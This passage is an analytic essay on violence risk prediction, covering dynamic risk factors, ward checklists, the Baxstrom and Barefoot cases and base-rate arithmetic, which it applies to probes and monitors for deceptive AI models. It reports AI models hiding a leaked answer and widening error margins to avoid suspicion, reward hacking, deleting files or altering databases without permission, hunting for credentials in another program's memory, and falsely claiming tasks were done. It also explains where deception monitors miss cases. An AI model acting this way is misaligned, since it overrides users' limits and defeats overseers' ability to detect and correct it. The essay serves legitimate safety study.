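Studies with only two measurements are much weaker, because some of the apparent change is measurement error. If each rating has a reliability of $r$ (the share of its variation that isn't error) and the two ratings have a correlation of $c$, the reliability of the difference between them is

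$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

With a respectable $r$ of 0.8 and a $c$ of 0.7, the reliability of measured change is only 0.33, so two thirds of its variation would be noise. That much noise could easily hide a real link between change and violence. Ratings made from memory can also be wrong. In one of the larger studies with two measurements, on 400 sex offenders, supervising officers had to recall an offender's mood from up to five years earlier, and they already knew who had reoffended.

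More than a dozen studies have since tested whether changes predict reoffending, though many measured crime in general rather than violence, and their results don't all agree. *Changes in Dynamic Risk Factors Predict Short-Term Institutional Violence* (Wilson, Desmarais and colleagues) found that changes did predict violence, but it had only 30 patients. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Dynamic Risk* (Olver, Thornton and Beggs Christofferson, 2021) used records on more than 1,200 men treated for sexual offences and found that improvement on each dynamic item was associated with less reoffending. *Does Dynamic Risk Change Predict Recidivism?* (Tanner-Dempsey, 2023) still concluded that consistent evidence linking change during treatment to reoffending was lacking.

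Very few studies reach the last step. *Change process in psychotherapy for criminal offenders* reviewed 163 publications on how offenders change in therapy, and only seven were randomised trials. Even a successful trial may not show which change in the patients produced the result. *Understanding dynamic risk factors for violence* argues that a factor is truly dynamic only if changing it reduces violent reoffending, and concludes that few of the usual factors qualify.

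Anxiety and depression show why the last step matters. Douglas and Skeem describe early results from a multinational study in which increases in these symptoms strongly predicted later violence among psychiatric patients. They also cite a review of treatment programmes for offenders, which found that programmes concentrating on anxiety, depression and low self-esteem reduced reoffending less than those concentrating on factors such as hostility and attitudes that favour crime. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because they come from different populations. But a clinic that treated anxiety because it predicted violence might prevent less violence than it expected.

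### Predicting the next 24 hours

Hospital wards use the idea of a risk state most directly. Nurses fill in short checklists, often daily, to predict violence over the next 24 hours.

The Brøset Violence Checklist gives one point for each of six signs: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a study of a Danish forensic department that has recorded the checklist daily since 2005, gives the standard guidelines for interpreting the score. A score of 0 means low risk. A score of 1 or 2 means moderate risk, and staff should take preventive measures. At 3 or more, staff should act immediately and prepare for an attack. If Daniel were irritable, boisterous and making verbal threats this morning, he would score 3, whatever his criminal record.

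The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, or DASA, has seven items: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff deny a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. A nurse can score them without a long interview, using what staff have seen on the ward in the past day.

Both checklists seem to work better on wards than tools built for longer periods, according to a review cited by Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues (2023) in *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital*. But in the nine studies of adolescents that Väätäinen, Björkqvist and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, the standard DASA had AUCs between 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and 0.69. The Brøset checklist and two tools made for young people had AUCs between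 0.70 and 0.95. Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, knew of no large study of how the DASA performed across different kinds of ward.

The higher figures may overstate how well the checklists predict violence. Väätäinen and colleagues counted verbal threats and attacks on objects as violence, and the Brøset checklist gives points for both. If the studies they reviewed also counted these as violence, a patient who threatened a nurse on Monday and again on Tuesday would count as a correct prediction. That is useful to a nurse starting a shift, but the checklist would mostly be detecting aggression that had already begun.

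### Updated scores against a single score

If risk states matter, a recent score should predict better than an old one. The best evidence comes from people on parole or probation, whose officers rate them repeatedly.

*Identifying Change in the Likelihood of Violent Recidivism*, by Howard and Dixon, used repeated assessments from the Offender Assessment System in England and Wales. Rieger and colleagues summarise a study of this system in which officers reassessed people every three months for up to four and a half years. A person's latest assessment predicted non-sexual violence over the next three months better than the assessment from their release. Rieger and colleagues also report that, for men convicted of sexual offences, either the latest score or an average of earlier scores predicted better than the first score.

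New Zealand parole officers use a 19-item tool called the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry, or DRAOR. They use it to rate stable factors, acute factors and strengths, such as support from law-abiding friends. In a study of 3,421 people with 68,667 weekly assessments, the latest score improved predictions of reoffending in the following week or two, even after the researchers accounted for static risk and the first DRAOR score.

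Rieger and colleagues tried the same tool on about 11,400 people in Iowa, and the latest scores predicted no better than the first ones. The most likely reason is that the scores hardly changed. Iowa's officers completed the whole scale every three months and the acute part monthly, and their software had an auto-fill system. If it copied old answers forward, some "updated" scores may have been old ones. Rieger and colleagues also followed everyone for a fixed year, whereas the New Zealand researchers looked only one or two weeks ahead. Someone's anger this week should predict their behavior next week better than their behavior next spring.

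Researchers also disagree about whether a change in a risk score helps predict reoffending once the current score is known. Suppose two parolees both score 8 today, but one scored 4 last month and the other scored 12. *Does Risk Change Simply Indicate Current Risk for Recidivism or Something More?* (Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek, 2023) reviews this question. Rieger and colleagues describe a study of high-risk men in New Zealand in which the current score and recent change together predicted reconviction better than either did alone. Total change since release was the weakest predictor. So an officer should probably give more weight to a man's current score and its change over the past few weeks than to its total change since he left prison.

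Even the current level can look more useful than it is. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* reports that ratings of violent thoughts or intentions had an AUC of 0.64 when made in an earlier period and 0.79 when made close to the time of the violence. The paper calls the second analysis causal. Timing may well explain the gap, since violent thoughts can pass. But a person who has just hit somebody is also more likely to be rated high for violent intent, so part of the 0.79 could reflect the violence's effect on the rating.

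### Traits and states in a language model

Traits and states are easier to separate in a language model than in a person. The model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so its dispositions stay the same until somebody trains it again. Its activations change with every token and depend only on the text so far. A patient's anger can last overnight, but a model's state doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the model reads notes it saved earlier.

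Anthropic uses persona vectors to measure character traits. Researchers prompt models to act with different personalities, such as "cautious" or "perfectionist", and contrast the activations to find a direction for each one. For emotion vectors, they contrast activations on stories whose characters feel a particular emotion. A high reading for "desperate" means the activations resemble those on stories about desperate people. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, or even that the desperation is the model's own. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same direction responded to the feelings of a fictional character, a user or the model. A user's distress could therefore cause the model to be flagged as desperate.

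In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that training had changed the traits more than the states. It gave the same passages to the model and to its base version, which had learned to predict text but hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. Emotion vectors had similar readings in both, but persona vectors for rigour had higher readings in the trained model.

Anthropic also cut off transcripts just before a known misdeed and let each version of the model continue. The trained model was more prone to cheat on tasks and do more than the user wanted, and somewhat less prone to deceive or act destructively. Anthropic had trouble tracing these changes to particular features, but in some cases could trace them to training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

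The division isn't perfect, because a persona vector's reading also goes up and down during a task. A developer can learn about a trait from the average reading over thousands of varied transcripts, and about a state from a sudden drop. These correspond to $m_i$ and $d_{it}$ for Daniel.

One of Anthropic's transcripts shows how quickly a state can change. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so the leak was probably an accident, and a test of the model's internals at that point would have found nothing. Once the model had seen the answer, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. It submitted the leaked number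 without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

### Desperation and repeated failure

Anthropic found that activation of the vectors for frustration and desperation rises when Mythos Preview repeatedly fails at a task. In some cases, activation was high before the model did something undesirable, such as reward hacking.

Anthropic describes one such rise and fall in detail. A user asked the model to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" reading climbed, and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up but kept going. The reading fell when the model settled on setting the free variables to zero, which made the claim trivial. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the reading jumped again when the model briefly doubted that the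 trick would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose towards the end, as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris describes this pattern as desperation dropping once the model finds a path, even if the path is a reward hack. In this transcript, the model settled for a weaker result and didn't exactly game a test, but a flag based on the current reading would still have turned off just as the model committed to a bad answer. A developer would do better to use the highest reading over the preceding stretch of work.

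Desperation doesn't always end in cheating. In another transcript, the model's tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get round the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading built up more slowly. The model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", and tried writing its output into file names and sending it through internet address lookups. In the end it drafted and redrafted an apology as the "sorry" reading rose. Some of those workarounds might worry a security team, but the model admitted that it couldn't answer the question.

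These transcripts show that desperation changes and sometimes comes before bad behaviour, but they can't show that it causes the behaviour. Testing that requires altering the desperation, as researchers did in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Peiris summarises. Adding the desperation vector increased reward hacking, although the model's writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased reward hacking, but in this case the model wrote in agitated capitals and openly stated that it meant to cheat.

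Peiris doubts that desperation is the right name for the cause. Peiris suggests that the model may be tracking its situation, such as running out of options, and that emotion vectors pick this up only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris also argues that real desperation should have shown in the writing, and that satisfaction makes no sense after a failed proof. Neither argument is decisive, because desperate people can behave calmly and someone who wrongly thinks they have proved something will feel satisfied.

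More importantly, steering can work even when the label is wrong. Suppose the cheating is driven by a direction $u$, and the desperation vector is $v$. If both have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, adding $a$ units of $v$ moves the activations $ac$ units along $u$. With $c$ at 0.5, adding 4 units of "desperation" moves the activations 2 units along the cheating direction. But if the activations move in some other harmful direction at right angles to $v$, the desperation reading won't change. So an emotion vector could pass the last step of the ladder and still miss a lot of danger.

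Peiris proposes checking this on the episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, such as the one with the widened margin of error. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes uses features and generated descriptions, but not emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor that relied on them would miss some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch.

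### Calm before destructive actions

Negative emotions don't always signal danger. Anthropic studied cases where an early version of Mythos Preview, without permission, did something hard to undo, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step, steered the model with various vectors, and let it continue from that point many times.

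| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the steps before destructive actions with the steps before the model stopped to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions, and negative emotions and careful personas were lower. The evidence here therefore covers both natural and deliberate changes, which is not true of most dynamic risk factors for human violence. But it consists of average differences, which, as with the brain scans, may be too small to make a good flag.

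Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it deliberate first, which tends to bring up the risks. Peiris objects that paranoia is an emotion but perfectionism is a personality trait, and that their similar effects are easier to explain if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. In both accounts, the model deliberates more and acts less destructively.

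Making models calmer, as the research on desperation alone might suggest, could reduce some kinds of misbehaviour but increase others. Taking calm away from Sonnet 4.5 led to more cheating, while adding peacefulness to the early Mythos Preview led to more destruction. These were different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so both effects might not appear in one model. But the results are a good reason to doubt any single scale running from safe, contented models to dangerous, unhappy ones.

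### When a stronger warning sign stops the act

The most surprising steering result concerns a feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code". A user had asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract credentials from another program's memory. The feature was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to read that memory.

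When Anthropic replayed the transcript with this feature strengthened, the model searched for credentials much less, though one might expect it to search harder. In many of the replays, it called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the idea of looking in memory didn't come up, and the model tried to finish the job by ordinary means.

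In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that such features have a double role. They represent the forbidden act, which makes it easier to think of, and also the fact that it is bad, which can trigger a refusal. A model acts only if it considers an action and doesn't refuse, so the chance of the act is

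$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{considers it}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{refuses, having considered it})\bigr)$$

Some invented figures show how the two effects can combine.

| Steering | Considers it | Refuses, having considered it | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly weakened | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately strengthened | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly strengthened | 95% | 80% | 19% |

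A linear probe with a positive weight on this feature would rate the last row as the most dangerous, although the model acts less than half as often there as it does with no steering. A negative weight would also be wrong, because it would rate moderate activation as safer than none. A developer would need either a rule that treats moderate and very high activation differently or a second measurement of whether the model was about to refuse.

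Anthropic has some further evidence for the double role. It compared the "unsafe and risky code" feature with its emotion vectors, and the ten most similar vectors all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was small, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three. Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.014, so the overlap is probably real, but it is far too small to show that the feature is mainly about disgust.

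A feature with an alarming label can therefore be a sign of caution as well as danger. The "guilt and shame" feature that was active when Mythos Preview emptied the files might mean that the model was doing something it represented as wrong, or that it was close to stopping. To find out which, researchers have to set the feature to several strengths, in several kinds of task, and see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

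### The limits of steering

Anthropic could change a single vector, but clinicians can't run experiments like that. Nobody could ethically make Daniel angrier to find out whether he would hit his neighbour. A hospital could randomly assign patients to anger treatment, but the treatment would also give them attention and something to do, and either of those might reduce violence even if the patients stayed just as angry.

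Anthropic added the "peaceful" vector at every token, sometimes in several layers, so it could still affect much more than the model's apparent mood. Very strong steering makes a model incoherent, and an incoherent model may do less harm only because it does everything worse. Anthropic reports that the refusals appeared well before that point, which makes the double role more credible. But steering can also push activations outside their normal range, so a feature that causes refusals at such strengths may never reach them without steering.

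The destructive-action experiments started from transcripts of real destructive acts, one step before the act, so they measured what makes a model take that final step. They provide little evidence about how a model reaches that point, or how often. Anthropic also ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which destructive behaviour was more pronounced than in the final version.

Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during training, so a feature that promoted an action in one version of a model might not promote it in the next. A developer who tested whether a warning feature promotes or suppresses an action, and then trained the model further, would have to repeat the test on the version the developer releases.

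## Base rates, thresholds and false alarms

A hospital that detains a patient as dangerous rarely finds out whether he would have hurt anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1966 ruling in *Baxstrom v. Herold* provided an unplanned test when it led New York to move 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary civil hospitals.

### What happened to the Baxstrom patients

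These patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and New York considered them among its most dangerous mental patients. Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20% of them assaulted anyone over the next four and a half years, counting attacks that caused no injury. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that after four years about half were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a correctional facility or a hospital for the criminally insane. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) counted 26 patients who had returned to such a hospital at some point. They tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records, but no factor clearly set them apart from the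 others.

If we count each detention as a prediction of violence, four out of five predictions were wrong. Steadman argues that the public hadn't noticed such errors because detention hides them. Nobody finds out that a detained patient would have been harmless if released.

Steadman later recalled that critics sometimes contested this conclusion heatedly. There are good reasons to doubt that it reflects psychiatrists' skill. Hospital staff and police miss many assaults. If their records had captured only half of the violent patients, the true PPV would have been 40%.

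The study also tested the patients' legal status more than anyone's clinical judgement. Many of the psychiatrists' opinions were probably years old by the time of the transfer. Because everyone in the group had the same label, there were no patients judged safe to compare them with. The 20% is the group's base rate, and it doesn't show how well psychiatrists could tell these patients apart. In a later analysis, Cocozza and Steadman refined their measure of dangerous behaviour and found two factors that, especially in combination, were strongly related to it and to later arrest. The patients therefore differed in risk in ways that their shared label did not reflect.

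Cocozza and Steadman ran a better test on defendants whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial. Psychiatrists had judged some of them dangerous and others not. Among those released within three years, police arrested 14% of the "dangerous" group (13 of 96) for a violent crime, and 16% of the others (11 of 70). Missing records probably don't explain this result, because they would have affected both groups. These psychiatrists seem to have done no better than chance.

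### "One in three" in court

Monahan's 1981 estimate that such predictions were wrong about two times in three came up in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury also had to find a probability that he would commit further criminal violence.

The prosecution called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined Barefoot. They answered a long hypothetical question describing the murder, his bad reputation and his four earlier convictions, all for non-violent offences. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury answered yes after an hour.

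The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court said that asking it to bar psychiatrists from testifying about dangerousness was like asking it to "disinvent the wheel". The majority quoted Monahan's estimate in a footnote, along with his later view that prediction might be possible in some circumstances. But it replied that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that a jury could weigh their testimony after hearing the other side. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, used the same estimate to conclude that Grigson and his colleague had at most a one in three chance of being right. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling the court's "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

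Blackmun was right that nothing could justify Grigson's certainty, but the estimate that one in three predictions of violence is correct didn't apply to Barefoot. It came from studies of mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent. The share of correct predictions depends on how common violence is in the group as well as on the psychiatrist's skill, and nobody had shown how common it was among people like Barefoot.

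### Accurate devices with mostly wrong alarms

A good metal detector can still give mostly false alarms when few people carry weapons. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, imagines an airport detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 is armed. Among a million passengers, the detector will catch 999 who are armed, but it will also sound for 99,900 who aren't, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. A detector that never sounded would be right about 99.9% of passengers, compared with 90% for this one, but it would miss every weapon.

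Mossman applied this reasoning to the early research on violence. He found four studies in Monahan's review from which he could calculate both sensitivity and specificity, and estimated AUCs of 0.48, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.82, with an average of 0.67. The lowest was for the defendants unfit to stand trial. Clinicians' predictions over several years were about as accurate as those over days or months, and better than chance on average, although most predictions of violence had been wrong.

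Mossman adds that Monahan usually treated a recommendation against release as a prediction of violence. But a psychiatrist might recommend keeping a man in hospital because he has a 30% chance of seriously hurting someone. If that estimate is right, seven out of ten such men will not seriously hurt anyone. A researcher who counts those seven as errors is measuring the psychiatrist's caution as much as the accuracy of the estimate.

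### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The study with an AUC of 0.76 was by Kozol and colleagues, who assessed patients in Massachusetts, most of them convicted sex offenders. Their team judged 49 patients dangerous and 386 safe, and all of them were later released. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| | Violent within about five years | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged dangerous | 17 | 32 | 49 |
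| Judged safe | 31 | 355 | 386 |
| Total | 48 | 387 | 435 |

The team's 32 false alarms made up 65% of the patients it judged dangerous, but only 8% of the patients who weren't violent. Researchers have called both figures the false positive rate. Mossman (1994), in *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, credits Hart, Webster and Menzies with noticing the problem. Monahan's "percent false positives" was the share of flags that were wrong, whereas Otto's 1992 review of later studies gave the share of non-violent people who had been flagged. Anyone who compared the two reviews and missed this difference could easily think that psychiatrists had become far better at predicting violence.

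Steadman's chapter uses the term in a third way, for the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. In Kozol's study, that ratio was nearly two to one. Research on probes uses the term in Otto's sense.

Kozol's results may also look better than they should. Steadman points out that some of the patients judged safe had stayed for treatment and then spent only 5 to 11 months in the community during the follow-up, while some of those judged dangerous spent 18 to 24 months there. The extra time to reoffend could explain part of the gap between 8% and 35%.

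### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the PPV from three numbers: the sensitivity $Se$, the false positive rate $FPR$ and the base rate $p$.

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + FPR \times (1-p)}$$

The top is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and flagged. The rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{Se}{FPR} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

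A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio, $Se/FPR$. In Kozol's study the sensitivity was 17/48, or 35%, and the false positive rate was 8.3%, so a judgement of "dangerous" multiplied the odds of violence by about 4.3, raising them from about 1:8 to about 1:2. In a group where the odds started at 1:99, the same judgement would have raised them only to about 1:23.

Clinicians can easily forget the base rate when the details of a case are alarming. Monahan's 1981 book, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, advised them to make it a prime consideration. It quotes the psychologist Saleem Shah, who wrote that if about 10% of a group will be violent and the evidence on an individual is unreliable, the prediction should stay very close to 10%.

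### Seventy-three samples

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results on 24,847 people in 73 samples from 13 countries. Over an average of about four years, 23.7% offended. The researchers excluded samples used to develop actuarial tools, because those tend to inflate accuracy. They got most of their data directly from the original investigators. In the main analysis, they counted a person as flagged if the tool rated them at moderate or high risk. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who didn't offend.

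| Tools for predicting | Samples | Median base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median PPV | Median NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 30 | 32% | 92% | 36% | 41% | 91% |
| Sexual offences | 20 | 17% | 88% | 34% | 23% | 93% |
| Any crime | 23 | 28% | 41% | 80% | 52% | 76% |

The violence tools, which included the HCR-20 and the VRAG, identified nearly everyone who became violent, but only by flagging most people. At a base rate of 32%, a tool with their sensitivity and specificity would flag 73% of those assessed. A flag was therefore weak evidence, raising the estimated chance of violence only from 32% to 41%. The absence of a flag was much more informative because it lowered the chance to 9%.

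Fazel and colleagues suggest using the tools to screen out low-risk people, and conclude that courts and hospitals shouldn't rely on the tools alone to decide whether to detain or release someone. They calculate that a hospital could discharge about ten people rated low-risk before one of them was violent. Whether that is safe enough depends on the kind of violence. Mossman doubts that most clinicians would ignore a 10% risk of serious violence, or treat a patient with that risk very differently from one with a 50% risk.

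The PPV of 41% also depends on the base rate. Suppose a clinic used the same violence tools on 10,000 outpatients, of whom 1% would become violent. The tools would flag 92 of the 100 violent patients and 6,336 of the 9,900 others. The PPV would be 92 out of 6,428, or 1.4%, so the clinic would have to detain about 70 flagged patients to detain one who would become violent. The NPV would rise to 99.8%, only slightly above the 99% chance that an unassessed patient would not become violent.

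This calculation assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same among outpatients, which may not be true. But Fazel and colleagues also expect a lower PPV in general psychiatry, where violence is less common than in the samples they reviewed.

### Moving the threshold

A clinic could reduce false alarms by flagging fewer people. When Fazel and colleagues counted only high-risk ratings as flags, specificity rose considerably and sensitivity fell. Mossman's 1994 paper shows the same trade-off in more detail. Its data come from Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who also worked on the VRAG. They had scored 618 mentally ill offenders and recorded who committed a violent offence after release. The base rate was 31%. Mossman divides the offenders into six groups by score, which gives five possible thresholds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures using Bayes' rule.

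| Groups flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV at the actual 31% base rate | PPV at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 41% | 12% | 61% | 3.4% |
| Top two | 60% | 22% | 55% | 2.7% |
| Top three | 72% | 31% | 51% | 2.3% |
| Top four | 87% | 51% | 43% | 1.7% |
| Top five | 95% | 75% | 36% | 1.3% |

All five rows describe the same tool, with an AUC of about 0.77. It catches 95% of violent offenders at one threshold and misses 59% of them at another, so supporters and critics could each report the figure that suits them. Stricter thresholds made each flag more reliable, but at a base rate of 1% even the strictest gave a PPV of only 3.4%. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed offender is compared with a false alarm.

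### When one response in 10,000 is deceptive

Deception by AI models in ordinary use may be much rarer than 1%. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than one completion in 10,000. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate, about as well as the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested on Llama. Among a million responses:

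- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, about one in 106, are correct. The probe is still very informative, because a flagged response is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. But anyone who investigated every flag would spend nearly all their time on honest responses.

For half of the flags to be right, the false alarms would have to be as few as the correct ones. That means

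$$FPR = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.9999} \approx 0.000095$$

or about 0.0095%, which is one false alarm in roughly 10,500 honest responses. Improving the sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the probe caught every deceptive response, with the false positive rate still at 1%, only about one flag in 101 would be right.

A test designed to provoke deception can give a completely different impression. *AgentDecept*, published in October 2026, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure. In some tasks, a supposed authority told the model not to do what the user had asked. In others, a tool failed or a file was corrupt. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with what the agent had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota while clearing out a mailbox and deleted nothing, but told the user it had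 deleted every eligible thread.

The table shows the PPV of the same imaginary probe at some of the deception rates that *AgentDecept* found, assuming the probe scores whole transcripts with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| Setting | Share deceptive | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure | 24.8% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash under pressure | 6.2% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra under pressure | 1.7% | 63% |
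| Ordinary use (assumed) | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The judge reached a clear decision on 472 transcripts from Claude Opus 5 and found no deception in any of them, so every flag on those transcripts would have been wrong. If a developer tuned a probe on Gemini 3.1 Pro's transcripts and found that 97% of its flags were right, they would be badly misled about how the probe would perform in ordinary use.

### Checking a flag with a second test

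One way to raise the PPV is to apply a second test only to the cases the first test flagged, where the base rate is higher. Mossman's 1994 paper gives an example with two invented tests and 1,000 people, 10% of them violent. The stricter test has 50% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. Its PPV is 36% when it is used on everyone and 50% when it is used only on people the looser test has already flagged. A test's PPV therefore depends on the group being tested.

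Suppose a developer ran a text monitor as accurate as the imaginary probe on the responses the probe had flagged. The odds that one of these responses is deceptive start at 95 to 9,999. The monitor's likelihood ratio is also 95, so if the monitor also flags a response, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1, and the PPV is 47%. The combination catches 90% of deceptive responses.

This works only if the two tools make unrelated mistakes. A probe and a text monitor may both flag a story about a con artist or an honest discussion of fraud. If the monitor also flagged half of the probe's false positives, the PPV after both checks would be only 1.8%. A developer can measure this overlap by running both tools on the same honest responses.

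### Many checks on one transcript

As with Anthropic's maximum-activation scores, a monitor that checks every turn will flag long transcripts more often. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a non-deceptive 200-turn transcript at least once is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. If one transcript in 10,000 were deceptive and the monitor caught 95% of those, only about one flagged transcript in 1,900 would be deceptive. To keep false alarms to 1% of 200-turn transcripts, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per turn.

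Daily checklists on a hospital ward have the same problem. If a checklist wrongly flagged each calm patient on 2% of days, 45% of calm patients would get at least one flag within a month.

Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch real deception. A probe that catches 20% of deceptive turns would catch 67% of transcripts with five such turns, if its misses were independent. A developer could also investigate only transcripts with at least two alarms, which would reduce the share of harmless transcripts flagged in the 200-turn example from 18% to 1.7%.

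Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A probe that reacts to talk of passwords may flag an honest transcript about a login system on many turns. When errors cluster like this, fewer honest transcripts are flagged than the formula predicts, but those that are flagged often get several flags, so requiring two alarms helps less.

### How a high AUC hides missed cases

*AgentDecept* tested a falsification probe, which looked for false claims about what an agent had found or done. The test used transcripts from Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without. The probe had an AUC of 0.979 but missed most cases of falsification at a strict threshold.

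| Neutral turns flagged | Falsified transcripts caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

With only 37 cases, these shares are rough. The true figure at the 1% threshold could be from about 10% to 34%, and even 34% is far below what most people would expect from an AUC of 0.979.

The AUC can be high because it covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. False positive rates below 1% take up the first hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A probe could catch nothing at those thresholds and still have an AUC of 0.99. If a developer needed a false positive rate of 0.0095%, the part of the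 curve that mattered would contribute less than 0.0001 to the AUC.

The researchers also combined the falsification probe with probes for concealment and evasive wording, in a detector that raised a flag if any of the three did. This detector had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 14 of 39 deceptive transcripts at the 2% setting, while the falsification probe alone caught 21. The combined detector probably caught fewer because three probes produce more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 2%. Adding probes for rare kinds of deception can therefore make a monitor worse at catching the common kind.

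*AgentDecept* measures false alarms per turn but detections per transcript, and the transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, flagging 1% of turns would flag about 15% of honest transcripts. Judging by the AUC, the real figure was probably much lower. If the researchers computed the AUC on whole transcripts, the honest transcript scored higher in only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one falsified transcript. At the 1% setting, 81% of falsified transcripts were below the threshold, and any honest transcript above it scored higher than all of them. So at most 0.021/0.81, or 2.6%, of honest transcripts were above the threshold. The false alarms were probably concentrated in a few transcripts, unless the neutral turns came from outside these transcripts.

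Even this test was far too small to show whether a probe could work when one response in 10,000 is deceptive. At the average length, 295 transcripts contain about 4,700 turns. A probe would have to score about 31,500 honest responses without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate was below 0.0095%. With one false alarm, it would have to score about 50,000.

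## Turning a score into a probability

Daniel's score of 7 on the invented instrument came with an estimated 30% risk of violence, based on earlier patients with similar scores. A hospital that relies on this estimate assumes that its own patients with similar scores will be violent about as often. If only 10% of them are, the instrument may still rank patients correctly, but the hospital will be acting on an estimate three times too high.

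### Three tools with the same ranking

Suppose three tools sort the same 100 patients into the same three groups but attach different probabilities to them.

| Group | Patients | Violent | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
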